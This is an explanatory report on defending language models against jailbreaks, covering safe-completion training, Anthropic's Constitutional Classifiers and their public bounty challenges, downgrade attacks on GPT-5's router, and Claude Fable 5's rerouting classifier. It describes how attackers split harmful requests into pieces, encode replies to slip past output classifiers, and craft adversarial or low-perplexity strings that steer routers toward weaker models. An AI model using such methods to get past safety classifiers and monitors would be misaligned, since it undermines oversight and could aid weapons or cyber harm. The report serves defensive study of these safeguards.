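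GPT-5's unsafe replies also tended to be less harmful than o3's. On requests related to biological weapons, graders rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe replies as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

Reviewers still judged about one reply in ten unsafe, and in the controlled comparison, safety declined slightly on malicious requests about illicit behaviour. Yuan and colleagues think these extra failures were probably of low severity. Because the requests came from ordinary ChatGPT traffic, the results are weak evidence of how well the method resists deliberate jailbreaks. Scoring the safety of each reply also doesn't prevent someone from collecting several permitted answers and combining them.

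Other researchers have since tried to make safe replies more useful without giving up refusals. *ALTSTEER* (2026), for example, doesn't change which requests a model refuses, but steers its refusals towards explanations and safer alternatives.

Safe-completion training may not solve the problem of shallow training either. Its reward covers the whole reply, but the model generates the replies that get scored. A well-trained model will rarely begin a reply harmfully, so it gets little training in recovering from harmful beginnings. The grader is also used only during training, so the deployed model has to apply the policy without it.

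## Constitutional Classifiers: a separate filter put to the test

A separate classifier can block a harmful answer even after an attacker has steered the model past its own refusal, because it evaluates the text regardless of how the attacker obtained it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's version of this defence, which checks requests with one classifier and replies with another. The defence mainly targets universal jailbreaks, and the published tests concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

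### Written rules as training data

The "constitution" is a list of plain-language rules describing permitted and forbidden content. In the version for chemical weapons, users may ask about household chemicals, common medicines or school chemistry, but not about how to acquire or purify restricted chemicals. The pupil's question about chlorine should therefore pass the filter.

Training a classifier takes many labelled examples, and Anthropic uses language models to write them. A model without safety training writes requests for each category in the constitution, then answers them. Another model removes any accidental refusals. Anthropic makes more examples by translating these, rewording them and putting them into the form of known jailbreaks. It also uses a model to generate further attacks, including long and multi-turn ones, and adds harmless material from contractors to reduce false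 positives. If a new danger appears, the company can revise the constitution and generate new examples instead of collecting them by hand.

The input classifier reads the whole prompt. It learns to block forbidden requests and attempts to set up a code for the reply, since the output classifier receives only the reply and might not recognise coded text.

The output classifier works while the model is writing. After each token, it estimates the probability that the complete reply will be harmful, and the system stops the reply if the estimate crosses a threshold. Users can therefore read a reply as it appears instead of waiting for a check of the finished text. Each training example has only one label, for the whole reply, and the classifier has to predict that label from every partial reply. The prediction used in training is

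p(t) = (1 − ω) · s(t) + ω · max(s(1), …, s(t))

Here s(t) is the classifier's score after t tokens, between 0 and 1, and ω rises from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of training. At the start, each score counts by itself, which keeps training stable. By the end, only the highest score so far counts, which matches how the system works in use. If the threshold is 0.7 and the scores run 0.1, 0.8, 0.2, the system stops the reply at the second token, so the low third score has no effect.

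### Two months of paid attacks

Anthropic first paid outsiders to attack a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It invited 405 people through HackerOne, which runs bug bounty programmes, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 of them actively took part. Sharma and colleagues estimate that these participants spent a total of 4,720 hours on the attacks, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417.

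The participants had to get answers to ten forbidden questions. A language model compared each answer with a list of details that an unguarded model typically gave, and an answer passed if it scored at least half as high as the unguarded model's answer.

None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions. Nine succeeded on more than six, but when the grader required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, none succeeded on more than five. One report had seemed to succeed completely, but Anthropic traced this to a software fault, which let up to 128 tokens through after the classifier had flagged a reply and would have done so even with a perfect classifier.

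Simon Willison, a software developer, was disappointed that the challenge asked for a single universal jailbreak, because a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would also reveal worrying gaps. The nine reports lend his objection some support. Sharma and colleagues reply that many high-scoring answers were less useful than their scores suggest. Participants had often reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, or made the model write so much that it happened to mention many of the expected details.

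The researchers also tried to estimate how much partial success would help an attacker. They modelled a weapons project as a series of steps, each with an assumed 60% chance of a detailed answer, based on the best participant's result. The chance of getting detailed answers for all steps in a ten-step project would then be 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. But this treats the steps as independent and equally hard, whereas in the test the hardest question was jailbroken in four reports and the easiest in more than 30. An attacker might also find the missing steps elsewhere. The researchers offer the model only as an illustration.

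The prototype's more basic problem was that it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site. A filter that blocks that much should be hard to get past, but it would be unusable on a homework site.

### A version people could use

Anthropic then trained smaller classifiers, based on Claude 3.5 Haiku, with many more permitted categories and new thresholds. It tested them on machine-generated jailbreak prompts about chemical weapons. The attacks succeeded 86% of the time on Claude without the classifiers and 4.4% with them.

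The classifiers increased compute use by 23.7% and refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in the sample of 5,000. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a blog post with the same title as the paper, says the increase in refusals was not statistically significant. The increase was more noticeable for chemistry questions.

The 86% is higher than a typical jailbreak success rate because the researchers had kept only prompts that worked on a model without safety training. On a random sample of prompts from the bounty programme, Claude without classifiers gave harmful answers only about 14% of the time. The prototype's input classifier cut this to 2%, and both classifiers together cut it to 0.5%. Both tests showed a similar relative reduction, roughly twentyfold to thirtyfold, which is probably a better guide than either starting rate. But neither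 test involved people who were attacking the improved version and could adapt to it.

### The public challenge

From 3 to 10 February 2025, anyone could try to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet, guarded by Constitutional Classifiers, to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic, 13,960 people tried. The 339 who got past the first question spent about 3,700 hours in total and held more than 300,000 chats.

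Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four entrants did in the last two. Valen Tagliabue was the first. The team of Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova was the first to do so with what Anthropic considered a universal jailbreak. Hunter Senft-Grupp's method was borderline universal, because it needed parts of an answer as input and changes for some questions. Andres Aldana passed every level without a universal method. Anthropic had offered $10,000 for the first complete pass and $20,000 for the first universal one, and eventually paid the four entrants $55,000 in total.

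Each of them had needed at least 33 hours, and 50 on average, according to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025). Their answers usually contained less detail than an unguarded model's. On the sixth question, for example, the successful answers scored 6.0 on average, against 9.6 for the unguarded model's. But on the second question they scored slightly higher than the unguarded model's, and the entrants had no reason to improve an answer once it had passed. The gap may therefore make the jailbreaks look weaker than they were.

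The conditions favoured the attackers in two ways. They learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was good enough, while somebody building a real weapon would have to find out by trying the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal operation it could patch them. But the classifiers it later deployed were smaller and had to produce fewer false positives, so an attacker might need less time to get past them.

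### The layers around the filter

Anthropic first deployed the classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, initially for biological weapons only. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes them as one part of a layered defence that also includes finding jailbreaks and repairing the damage. More powerful classifiers check stored conversations afterwards, since they don't have to keep pace with a live reply. A permanent bug bounty pays people to report jailbreaks, and contractors watch public forums and black markets for them.

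When a new jailbreak turns up, a language model can write many variations of it, and Anthropic trains a classifier on these. This works better against attacks similar to the original than against unfamiliar ones. Adjustments to the classifiers often take one to ten days, while a flaw in the basic design could take months to fix.

This effort targets a narrow set of dangers. *State of Jailbreaks* (Xander Davies, 2025) reports tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which jailbreaks for biological misuse took about five hours to find and those for other harmful content took ten minutes.

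### Constitutional Classifiers++

Further testing found two kinds of attack that could get past the two original classifiers. Some attackers split a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces, scattered them across a long prompt, and left the model to put them together. Others had the model disguise its reply so that it made sense only when read with the request, which the output classifier did not receive.

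These tricks often make the model less useful. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, one cut Claude Opus 4's score from 74.2% to 49%, and another cut it to 32.3%. Since the drop depends on the trick, somebody may find one that reduces performance even less than these two did.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) introduced a successor that closes the gap with an "exchange classifier", which judges the reply together with the request. This classifier uses a larger model than the old output classifier, so the safeguards required 50% more compute.

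To reduce compute, the researchers first ran all traffic through a classifier that needed less of it, which passed about 10% of the traffic to the more demanding one. The first classifier can be oversensitive without annoying users because its flags only trigger a second check.

The final system replaces this first stage with a linear probe, which reads the guarded model's internal activations. The model has to calculate these anyway, and the probe only multiplies each by a learned weight and adds up the results:

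z(t) = w · a(t) + b

Here a(t) is the list of activations at token t from all the model's layers, w is the list of weights, and b is a constant. A higher z means that the exchange is more likely to be harmful. The researchers estimate that a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations, roughly 21,000 times as many.

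Training such a probe takes some care. A single odd token can produce a high score, so the researchers average the scores over 16 tokens. They also have only one label per exchange, although a harmful reply may begin harmlessly. If the same opening leads to harm in one example and not in another, ordinary training pushes the probe towards even odds for that opening. The researchers therefore weight each position's contribution to the training by

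e^z(t) / Σ e^z

where z now stands for the averaged score and the sum runs over all positions in the exchange. A position with a score of −3 gets about one four-hundredth of the weight of a position with a score of 3. The harmless opening hardly counts, while a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange counts heavily.

In production, the probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. For these cases, the system combines the two scores, with 55% of the weight on the probe and 45% on the classifier. The two make somewhat different mistakes, and on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from attackers, a combination of them did better than either alone. (The researchers chose the best weights on the same data they used for the comparison, which flatters the result a little, although equal weights did nearly as well.)

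The researchers had people attack each version of the system. In this table, a high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got the system to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Relative computing cost | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Production requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
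| Exchange classifier | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds roughly 1% to the computation needed on Claude Opus 4 traffic, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 system.

The gain in robustness is less certain. In about 1,736 hours of attacks, testers found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak in the final system, and its rate of vulnerabilities per attempt was the lowest of the four. But that rate is based on a single discovery. If the final system had been exactly as vulnerable per attempt as the two classifiers in sequence, and discoveries were independent, there would still have been a nearly 50% chance of finding at most one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. Even at the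 rate of the oldest system in the table, the chance would have been about 12%. The guarded models and some of the questions also changed between tests.

Cunningham and colleagues report that experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two classifiers in sequence, using automated tools and substantial effort, although no bounty participant had found one that answered every question.

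Anthropic's claim about false positives also needs qualifying. In its blog post, Anthropic says the final system's refusal rate of 0.05%, measured over a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, is an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38% in early 2025. Compared with Anthropic's later version of the original design, shown in the first row of the table, the drop is only about a third, and both intermediate systems refused less than the final one. Most of the improvement therefore seems to have come from something other than the new architecture.

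### When nearly every flag is false

When harmful requests are rare, even a classifier with a very low error rate can produce mostly false flags. Suppose a provider receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are harmful. A classifier that detects 99% of the harmful requests flags 99 of them. If it also flags 0.1% of the harmless requests, it raises about 10,000 false flags, so only about 1% of its flags are correct.

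In general, the share of flags that are correct is

h · d / (h · d + (1 − h) · f)

where h is the share of requests that are harmful, d is the share of these that the classifier detects, and f is the share of harmless requests that it flags. The next table varies only f. It generously keeps detection at 99%, although a classifier with fewer false positives would normally miss more attacks as well.

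| Harmless requests flagged | False flags | Correct flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 99 | 1% |
| 0.05% | 5,000 | 99 | 2% |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 99 | 9% |
| 0.001% | 100 | 99 | 50% |

Perfect detection would add only one correct flag, while cutting the false-positive rate to a tenth would remove 9,000 false ones. Axelsson (1999) made the same argument about software that looks for break-ins on computer networks in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, and concluded that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor in such software's performance.

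Developers therefore tend to set a limit on false positives and then catch as many attacks as that limit allows. Sharma and colleagues chose their thresholds this way, requiring, among other limits, that the classifiers add at most 0.5 percentage points to the false-positive rate on a public collection of real multi-turn conversations.

How many false positives are tolerable depends on what happens after a flag. If the system only blocks a reply, the pupil loses a minute, and a provider may reasonably accept a hundred wrongly blocked replies to stop one request for help with a weapon. Anthropic chose a wider blocking margin for Claude Fable 5. Closing an account after one flag would be harder to justify, because about 99 of every 100 customers affected would be innocent (assuming one flag each).

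For the same reason, people can't review every flag. At five minutes each, the 10,099 flags in the example would take about 840 hours, or eight and a half hours for every harmful request found. A second classifier can remove many of the false flags before anyone looks at them, but reviewers still need a way to decide which flags to review first.

### Counting flags per account

One way to find people searching for jailbreaks is to look for accounts that repeatedly trigger the classifier. A harmless user who sends 1,000 requests, each with a 0.05% chance of a false flag, gets half a flag on average. If the flags are independent, this user has only about a 1 in 6,000 chance of getting five or more, while someone searching for a jailbreak may get that many in an afternoon.

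Cunningham and colleagues used this difference in their own study to separate real attackers from people who were just using the free access. They counted only participants who had more than 5% of their requests refused, a hundred times the final system's refusal rate in ordinary traffic.

Later automated testing by the UK AI Security Institute still found failures in Constitutional Classifiers, as Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues report in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*. They propose monitoring batches of requests as well as single ones, because the search for a jailbreak set off many flags before it succeeded. After the public challenge, Anthropic had similarly suggested investigating users who keep triggering the classifiers.

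False flags are not really independent, though. A toxicologist may trigger the classifier every working day, so a provider that closes accounts after a fixed number of flags would lose legitimate users. Large customers also need different treatment. If the homework site sends 100,000 requests a month, a false-positive rate of 0.05% gives it about 50 flags even if none of its pupils is an attacker. The provider would have to judge the number of flags against the site's traffic, and it could trace them to one pupil only if the site passes on an identifier for each user.

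## The GPT-5 router: can a user choose the weaker model?

Unlike the testers of Anthropic's classifiers, many ChatGPT users since August 2025 haven't known which model they were talking to, because OpenAI's GPT-5 included a router that chose a model for each request. If some models are easier to jailbreak than others, an attacker could try to make the router pick one of those, which is called a downgrade attack. A security firm soon claimed to have done this to GPT-5. Its evidence is thin, but research on other routers shows that the general risk is real.

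### How a router chooses

Strong models cost more to run than weak ones, and many questions don't need them. On the homework site, a small model can name the capital of Peru, while a geometry proof may need a large one. A typical router gives each request x a difficulty score, S(x), and compares it with a threshold, τ:

S(x) < τ: weak model
S(x) ≥ τ: strong model

If τ is 0.6, a question that scores 0.1 goes to the weak model and a proof that scores 0.8 goes to the strong one. The operator sets τ using a sample of earlier requests. To send 30% of traffic to the strong model, the operator picks the value that 30% of the sample scores at or above. This works only if the sample resembles the real traffic. Shafran, Schuster and colleagues (2025) found in *Rerouting LLM Routers* that, with a threshold set on general chat questions, about 98% of school mathematics and multiple-choice questions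 went to the strong model.

The scoring has to be cheap, or it would use up the money the router saves. Shafran and colleagues studied four open-source routers that score requests in different ways:

- The similarity router looks up similar past requests and checks which model people preferred for them.
- The matching router learns numerical descriptions of models and requests, and predicts how well they fit.
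- The classifier router uses a small language model, BERT, to predict which model will answer better.
- The rating router has a fine-tuned Llama model rate the request's difficulty from 1 to 5.

All four depend on text that the user writes, so a user can try to change the score by changing the text.

### What OpenAI disclosed

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) describes a fast model for most questions, a reasoning model called GPT-5 thinking for harder ones, and a router that picks between them based on the type of conversation, its complexity, the tools it needs and the user's stated wishes. Users could get the reasoning model by asking the system to think hard, so OpenAI intended their wording to affect which model they got. OpenAI trained the router on signals such as when users switched models, which replies they preferred and whether answers were correct. It doesn't mention safety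 among these signals, though its list may be incomplete.

There was also an official way to reach a smaller model without tricking the router. Once users reached their usage limits, a mini version of each model answered their remaining questions, so anybody could get one by sending enough messages. Whether this would help an attacker depends on how well the mini models resist jailbreaks, which OpenAI's announcement doesn't cover.

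Safeguards may also have differed between the two main models. As a precaution, OpenAI treated GPT-5 thinking as if it could help a novice cause severe biological harm, and protected it with always-on classifiers and with monitors that checked its reasoning. OpenAI didn't say how many of these protections also covered the fast model. Some difference could be reasonable, because a less capable model doesn't have as much dangerous knowledge to reveal.

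Fortune (2025) reports that the router was buggy at launch and that OpenAI fixed it after users complained. Jiaxuan You, who studies routers at the University of Illinois, suspected that GPT-5's router sometimes sent parts of one query to different models, but he couldn't confirm it. Adversa AI, the security firm that reported the downgrade attack, had the same difficulty.

### Adversa AI's evidence

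Adversa AI's *PROMISQROUTE*, a blog post from 19 August 2025, presents the attack as a new class of vulnerability. The firm took an older jailbreak that GPT-5 refused in its default setting and added a short introduction meant to steer the router. GPT-5 then complied almost at once. When the testers manually selected GPT-5 thinking, it refused after nearly a minute.

This shows that the response changed from refusal to compliance at least once after the text was added. Adversa AI doesn't report a success rate or the number of attempts. It used reply speed and refusal patterns to infer which model had answered. The firm concedes that in an earlier test, meant to reach the older GPT-4o, a smaller GPT-5 model may have answered instead.

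Other explanations also fit. Chatbots aren't deterministic, so one model can refuse a request and later accept it. That could explain why GPT-5's refusals varied more than Adversa AI expected from a "deterministic" model, which first led it to suspect a router. The introduction may also have worked as an ordinary jailbreak on the fast model, without changing the route.

A better test would have been to send the jailbreak directly to each model many times, with and without the introduction. If the fast model complied equally often in both cases and the reasoning model refused in both, a change from refusal to compliance in the default setting would suggest that the router was responsible.

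Some of Adversa AI's broader claims are even weaker. The firm says requests can end up at GPT-4, and SecurityWeek's *GPT-5 Has a Vulnerability* adds GPT-3.5, but OpenAI described only GPT-5 models and their mini versions, and said GPT-5 was replacing GPT-4o as the default. Adversa AI's estimate that routing saves OpenAI $1.86 billion a year relies on guesses about how much traffic each model receives, which the firm warns against treating as fact.

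Adversa AI sells AI security, so it profits from attention to such flaws. It calls the problem "unfixable" in its post but later proposes several fixes. These are reasons to ask for more evidence than a few successful chats, though they don't make the finding false.

Later mentions of the router claim add no independent evidence. SecurityWeek quotes Adversa AI's chief executive, Alex Polyakov, but no response from OpenAI. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI responded to questions about another firm's jailbreak tests of GPT-5, but those tests didn't concern the router claim. *RerouteGuard* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) repeats the claim and the estimated savings as background, but its experiments used other routers.

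### Text that raises the score

Seven months before GPT-5's release, Shafran and colleagues showed that users can manipulate routers in the opposite direction, making them send easy requests to the strong model. A customer might do this to get better answers than they paid for, or a competitor might do it to run up a company's bill.

Researchers used an automated search to find strings of about ten tokens that raised a router's score. An attacker could put the same string in front of any request, so they needed to find it only once. When the researchers could query the target router's scores during the search, the strings moved between 73% and 100% of the weak model's requests to the strong model, depending on the router and the type of question. Strings found on one router also worked on others, with an average success rate of about 70%.

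The researchers then tried 40 of these strings on commercial routing services. In each case, GPT-4o was the stronger model.

| Service | Sent to GPT-4o before | Other requests moved to GPT-4o by the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Unify | 49% | 79 to 91% |
| NotDiamond | 82% | 15 to 21% |
| OpenRouter | 4% | all with 9 of the strings, none with the other 31 |

The attack raised the average cost on Unify by a factor of 1.7. On OpenRouter, the successful strings raised it more than eightfold. NotDiamond was more resistant, but it also saved less money because it already sent most requests to GPT-4o.

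The added text rarely made the models' answers worse. In a smaller test with GPT-4 as the strong model, accuracy on school mathematics rose from 62–68% to 85–90% because more questions reached GPT-4.

Plain instructions to treat a request as complex worked much less reliably. On the matching router, none of the four versions of such an instruction moved any request up to the strong model. In mathematics, they sent the weak model every question that would otherwise have gone to the strong one. This gives Adversa AI's claim some indirect support, because it shows that ordinary sentences can push requests down to a weaker model. But the effect varied so much between routers that it is weak evidence about GPT-5's.

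### Why filtering odd text failed

The strings look like gibberish, so an obvious defence is to block requests that contain unnatural text. Such text can be detected by its perplexity, which is high when text is hard for a language model to predict. Filtering by perplexity worked very well at first. For the similarity router, one threshold flagged 97% of the manipulated requests and only 3% of the normal ones.

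Shafran and colleagues then changed the search to reward ordinary perplexity as well as a high router score. In their example for the similarity router, the same threshold caught none of the new requests. Across ten strings per router, the filter's ROC-AUC averaged between 0.66 and 0.71 on mathematics questions and close to 0.5, the level of guessing, on the other two sets.

This disguise made the attack less effective. On multiple-choice questions, for example, the success rate against the classifier router fell from 100% to 66%. The paper still considers the attack successful, and it would be for someone who wants cheap access to a strong model. A filter that lowers the success rate is of some use, but not as the only defence.

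### Three reasons to attack a router

Zhang and colleagues distinguish three aims an attacker might have. The first is to raise a company's costs by diverting easy requests to the strong model, and the second is to lower the quality of its answers by diverting hard requests to the weak one. For both, the attacker would typically tamper with other people's requests before they reach the router. The third aim is to avoid safeguards. Here the attacker is the user, who wants a harmful request to reach a model that will answer it.

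Moving requests to the weak model was harder than moving them to the strong one. On school mathematics, an attack that used the router's scores moved between 86% and 99% of the easier questions to the strong model, while the same kind of attack moved between 10% and 95% of the harder questions to the weak one. Zhang and colleagues suggest that unusual text makes a request look more complex, which hinders an attacker who wants it to look easy.

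Short, readable requests were also easier to send to the weak model than long templates and nested stories, which often stayed on the stronger one. An attacker may therefore face a trade-off, because an elaborate jailbreak that would get a model to comply can also cause the router to select the better-protected model.

### The average and the worst route

A company that reports one safety figure for a routed system can hide a weak model behind a strong one. If a share q of harmful requests goes to the less safe model, the average failure rate is

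F = q · f(weak) + (1 − q) · f(strong)

where f is the share of harmful requests that each model answers. Suppose 90% of the traffic goes to a model that fails 1% of the time and 10% goes to one that fails 20% of the time. The average is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20%, or 2.9%. But an attacker who can choose the route faces a failure rate of 20%, about seven times the average.

The next table shows how different changes would affect the two figures.

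| System | Average failure rate | Rate for an attacker who chooses the route |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 2.9% | 20% |
| Only 1% of traffic goes to the less safe model | 1.2% | 20% |
| The less safe model fails 10% of the time | 1.9% | 10% |
| Both models fail 1% of the time | 1% | 1% |

Sending only 1% of traffic to the less safe model cuts the average by more than half but does nothing against this attacker. Developers should therefore test and report each route separately.

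The experiments by Zhang and colleagues fit this formula closely. They sent each of 50 harmful requests directly and inside each of four known jailbreaks, for a total of 250 prompts. GPT-4o, the strong model, gave harmful replies to 10.4% of them, and Mixtral 8x7B, the weak one, to 76.0%. The routers normally sent half of the prompts to each model. This table shows the results, in per cent, of the most effective attack on each router. The last column applies the formula to the share of prompts that went to Mixtral.

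| Router | Harmful replies before | Sent to Mixtral under attack | Harmful replies under attack | Predicted by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 45.2 | 61.4 | 52.4 | 50.7 |
| Matching | 42.8 | 96.2 | 73.4 | 73.5 |
| Similarity | 45.2 | 72.6 | 58.9 | 58.0 |
| Rating | 40.4 | 67.0 | 50.8 | 54.4 |

The predictions are all within four percentage points of the measured rates, so the added text seems to have worked almost entirely by changing the route. Adversa AI's test couldn't distinguish a change of route from an ordinary jailbreak.

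Only the matching router gave the attacker nearly full control. The size of the effect also depends on an unusually large gap between the two models, and we can't tell from these results how large the gap was within GPT-5. The attackers also had access to the routers. The best attacks on three of them used the router's own scores. The attack on the rating router supposedly needed no knowledge of it, but the researchers had used the same four routers to choose the questions they built the attack from.

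### Detecting attempts to change the route

General safety filters did little against the cost attacks. Zhang and colleagues found that Llama Guard did no better than chance, unsurprisingly, since the manipulated requests were harmless. A filter for prompt injections flagged nearly all requests, including normal ones. Taking a majority vote of four routers didn't help either, because the same text could work on several of them.

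RerouteGuard, the researchers' own defence, uses a small model trained to judge whether two requests are of the same kind or one is normal and the other manipulated. It compares each new request with four known normal ones and blocks the new request if most comparisons suggest manipulation. The check takes about 9 milliseconds.

On four sets of test questions, it detected almost every manipulated request. The paper reports an average false-positive rate below 2.5% in one place and below 4% in another. On a separate set of difficult but legitimate questions, it wrongly flagged about 4%.

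If attacks are rare, most of its flags would be false. Blocking every flagged request would then annoy many people with difficult questions, the users the strong model is meant for.

The attack also succeeded more often when the researchers adapted it to the detector. When they had access to the detector's internal workings, 26% to 32% of attempts got through. A weaker adaptive attack that used only the detector's scores failed completely.

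More importantly, the detection tests left out the 250 harmful prompts. Zhang and colleagues trained the detector with easy questions because they expected attackers to send these to the strong model, and they tested it against that attack. The near-perfect results therefore show that the detector can stop people from raising costs, but they don't show whether it can stop people from avoiding safeguards.

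How a system should handle a flagged request also depends on the attacker's aim. Shafran and colleagues suggest rejecting such requests or sending them all to the weak model, either of which would defeat an attempt to raise costs. But sending them to the weak model would give a user with a harmful request the model they wanted. For safety, it makes sense to send flagged requests to the better-protected model, even though this lets an attacker raise costs.

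### Choosing a defence

The most direct solution is to apply equal safeguards on every route, so that an attacker would gain nothing by changing the route. Polyakov recommended this in comments to SecurityWeek, along with a filter in front of the router. But companies use small models to save money, and an expensive check on every reply would cancel some of the saving.

The safeguards don't have to be identical, though. If a small model can't give useful instructions for making a pathogen, it may not need the strictest biology filter. The company should aim for a similar risk of serious harm on each route, which requires testing both what the small model can do and how often it refuses. Mixtral's results suggest companies shouldn't assume a cheaper model will also be safe.

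Filters before and after the router are a practical way to reach this goal, since every request passes through them whichever model is chosen. A filter before the router can catch openly harmful requests but will miss some that look innocent, so the system also needs a filter after it that checks the reply together with the conversation. A text filter can work with any model, but a probe of the kind Anthropic uses depends on one model's internal activations, so each model would need its own.

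A router can consider risk as well as difficulty. A short question about a dangerous chemical may be easy to answer but still belong with the best-protected model. OpenAI appears to have introduced something like this in September 2025. *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* (2025), an individual's investigation, describes prompts that went to a separate safety model instead of the one the user expected. It quotes OpenAI's head of ChatGPT as saying that the router was for "sensitive and emotional topics". Anthropic later used routing as a safeguard in Claude Fable 5, but sent flagged requests to a less capable model. A classifier produces the risk score, so attackers can try to manipulate that too.

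A router that is harder to manipulate would help most against people who want to raise costs. Adversa AI argues that routing is secure only if it ignores the content of requests. This would prevent the attack, but it would also defeat the router's main purpose, which is to separate easy questions from hard ones. Letting users choose the model openly is simpler, and it makes clear to the developer that every model on offer needs adequate safeguards.

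Companies can also look for accounts whose requests go to one model unusually often. Some of these accounts will belong to people who have unusual needs, and Shafran and colleagues note that an attacker could avoid detection by opening a new account for each request. For a free chatbot, this defence therefore depends on how well the company checks new accounts.

### OpenAI's partial withdrawal

On 11 December 2025, OpenAI stopped automatically switching users of its free and Go plans to a reasoning model. These users then got GPT-5.2 Instant unless they chose otherwise. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* quotes the company's release notes. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* puts the number of people affected in the hundreds of millions. Both articles discuss the change in terms of cost or speed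 rather than security.

For these users, the change removed the automatic choice of model that Adversa AI claimed to have manipulated. But it also made the fast model the default, so an attacker no longer had to manipulate that choice to reach it, and any weakness in its safeguards would have become easier to exploit.

When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it said it planned to combine the fast and reasoning models into one. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Luna now provides both the default replies and the Think option on its free and Go plans. If the same model answers either way, an attacker has no second model to seek out. The amount of reasoning could still matter, because OpenAI has trained its reasoning models to consider the safety policy before they answer. A developer would therefore need to test the quick and slow settings separately.

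## Claude Fable 5: a classifier that reroutes, and a shutdown over a jailbreak

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. When a classifier flags a request on a dangerous subject, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead. This switch is for safety, whereas OpenAI's router chose a model to suit the question. Three days after the release, a report of a jailbreak led the US government to restrict Fable 5, and Anthropic withdrew it from all customers for almost three weeks.

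### One model under two names

Anthropic sold the same underlying model in two forms. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had no such cybersecurity safeguards and was at first available only to partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for companies that defend important software. Anyone who got past all of Fable's cybersecurity safeguards would in effect have had Mythos, which Anthropic said had the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world.

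The new classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. At launch, most requests about biology and chemistry went to Opus 4.8, so the pupil's question about chlorine probably would have too. Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow range of questions about biological weapons. It widened the range partly because of a test in which models of this class did better than specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy. Anthropic hadn't trained its models for this task, and the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

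### What a fallback achieves

An attacker gains nothing by triggering this fallback on purpose, unlike in a downgrade attack, because anyone could already choose Opus 4.8 directly. The fallback also makes false positives less harmful. The pupil gets an answer from a good model instead of a refusal, so a developer can use a more sensitive classifier. The fallback is automatic in Anthropic's own applications. API customers have to set it up themselves, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for a later version. The homework site's programmer therefore has some influence over what happens to a flagged question.

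At launch, Anthropic said the fallback occurred in less than 5% of sessions on average. That can't be compared directly with the 0.05% of requests that the latest Constitutional Classifiers refused, because a session can contain many requests. If a session had 20 requests, each with an independent 0.25% chance of a flag, the chance of at least one flag would be 1 − 0.9975^20, or about 4.9%. The rate also varied widely between users, and a biologist would have met the fallback far more often than a novelist.

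Anthropic's evidence that the classifiers resist attacks came from several tests before the launch. A bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. The UK AI Security Institute didn't find one either, but made progress towards one in a short first round of testing. An outside partner, which Anthropic didn't name, sent Fable 5 single messages asking for help with cyberattacks, both plainly and with 30 public jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none of them.

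That last result is weak evidence about attacks spread over several turns. To test these, Anthropic used an automated attacker that had 400 turns and could start over or withdraw messages when the classifiers blocked it. Fable 5 resisted it better than Anthropic's earlier public models did, though the tasks were mostly simple. Anthropic said it hadn't yet seen a successful jailbreak on more complex and realistic tasks.

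### Four kinds of cyber request

After Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic published a detailed list of what its cyber classifiers should and shouldn't block. Much of the list concerns "dual use" work, which can help both attackers and defenders. A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use, and an exploit is code that takes advantage of that flaw.

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
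|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't easily find | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to trustworthy users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding vulnerabilities that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests, but still block a large fraction |
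| Benign use | Secure programming, debugging, installing security updates, analysing malware | Allow; any blocks are probably false positives |

Some prohibited activities also have defensive uses. For example, security teams regularly practise getting past detection software. Anthropic prohibits help with this because attackers gain far more from it than defenders do.

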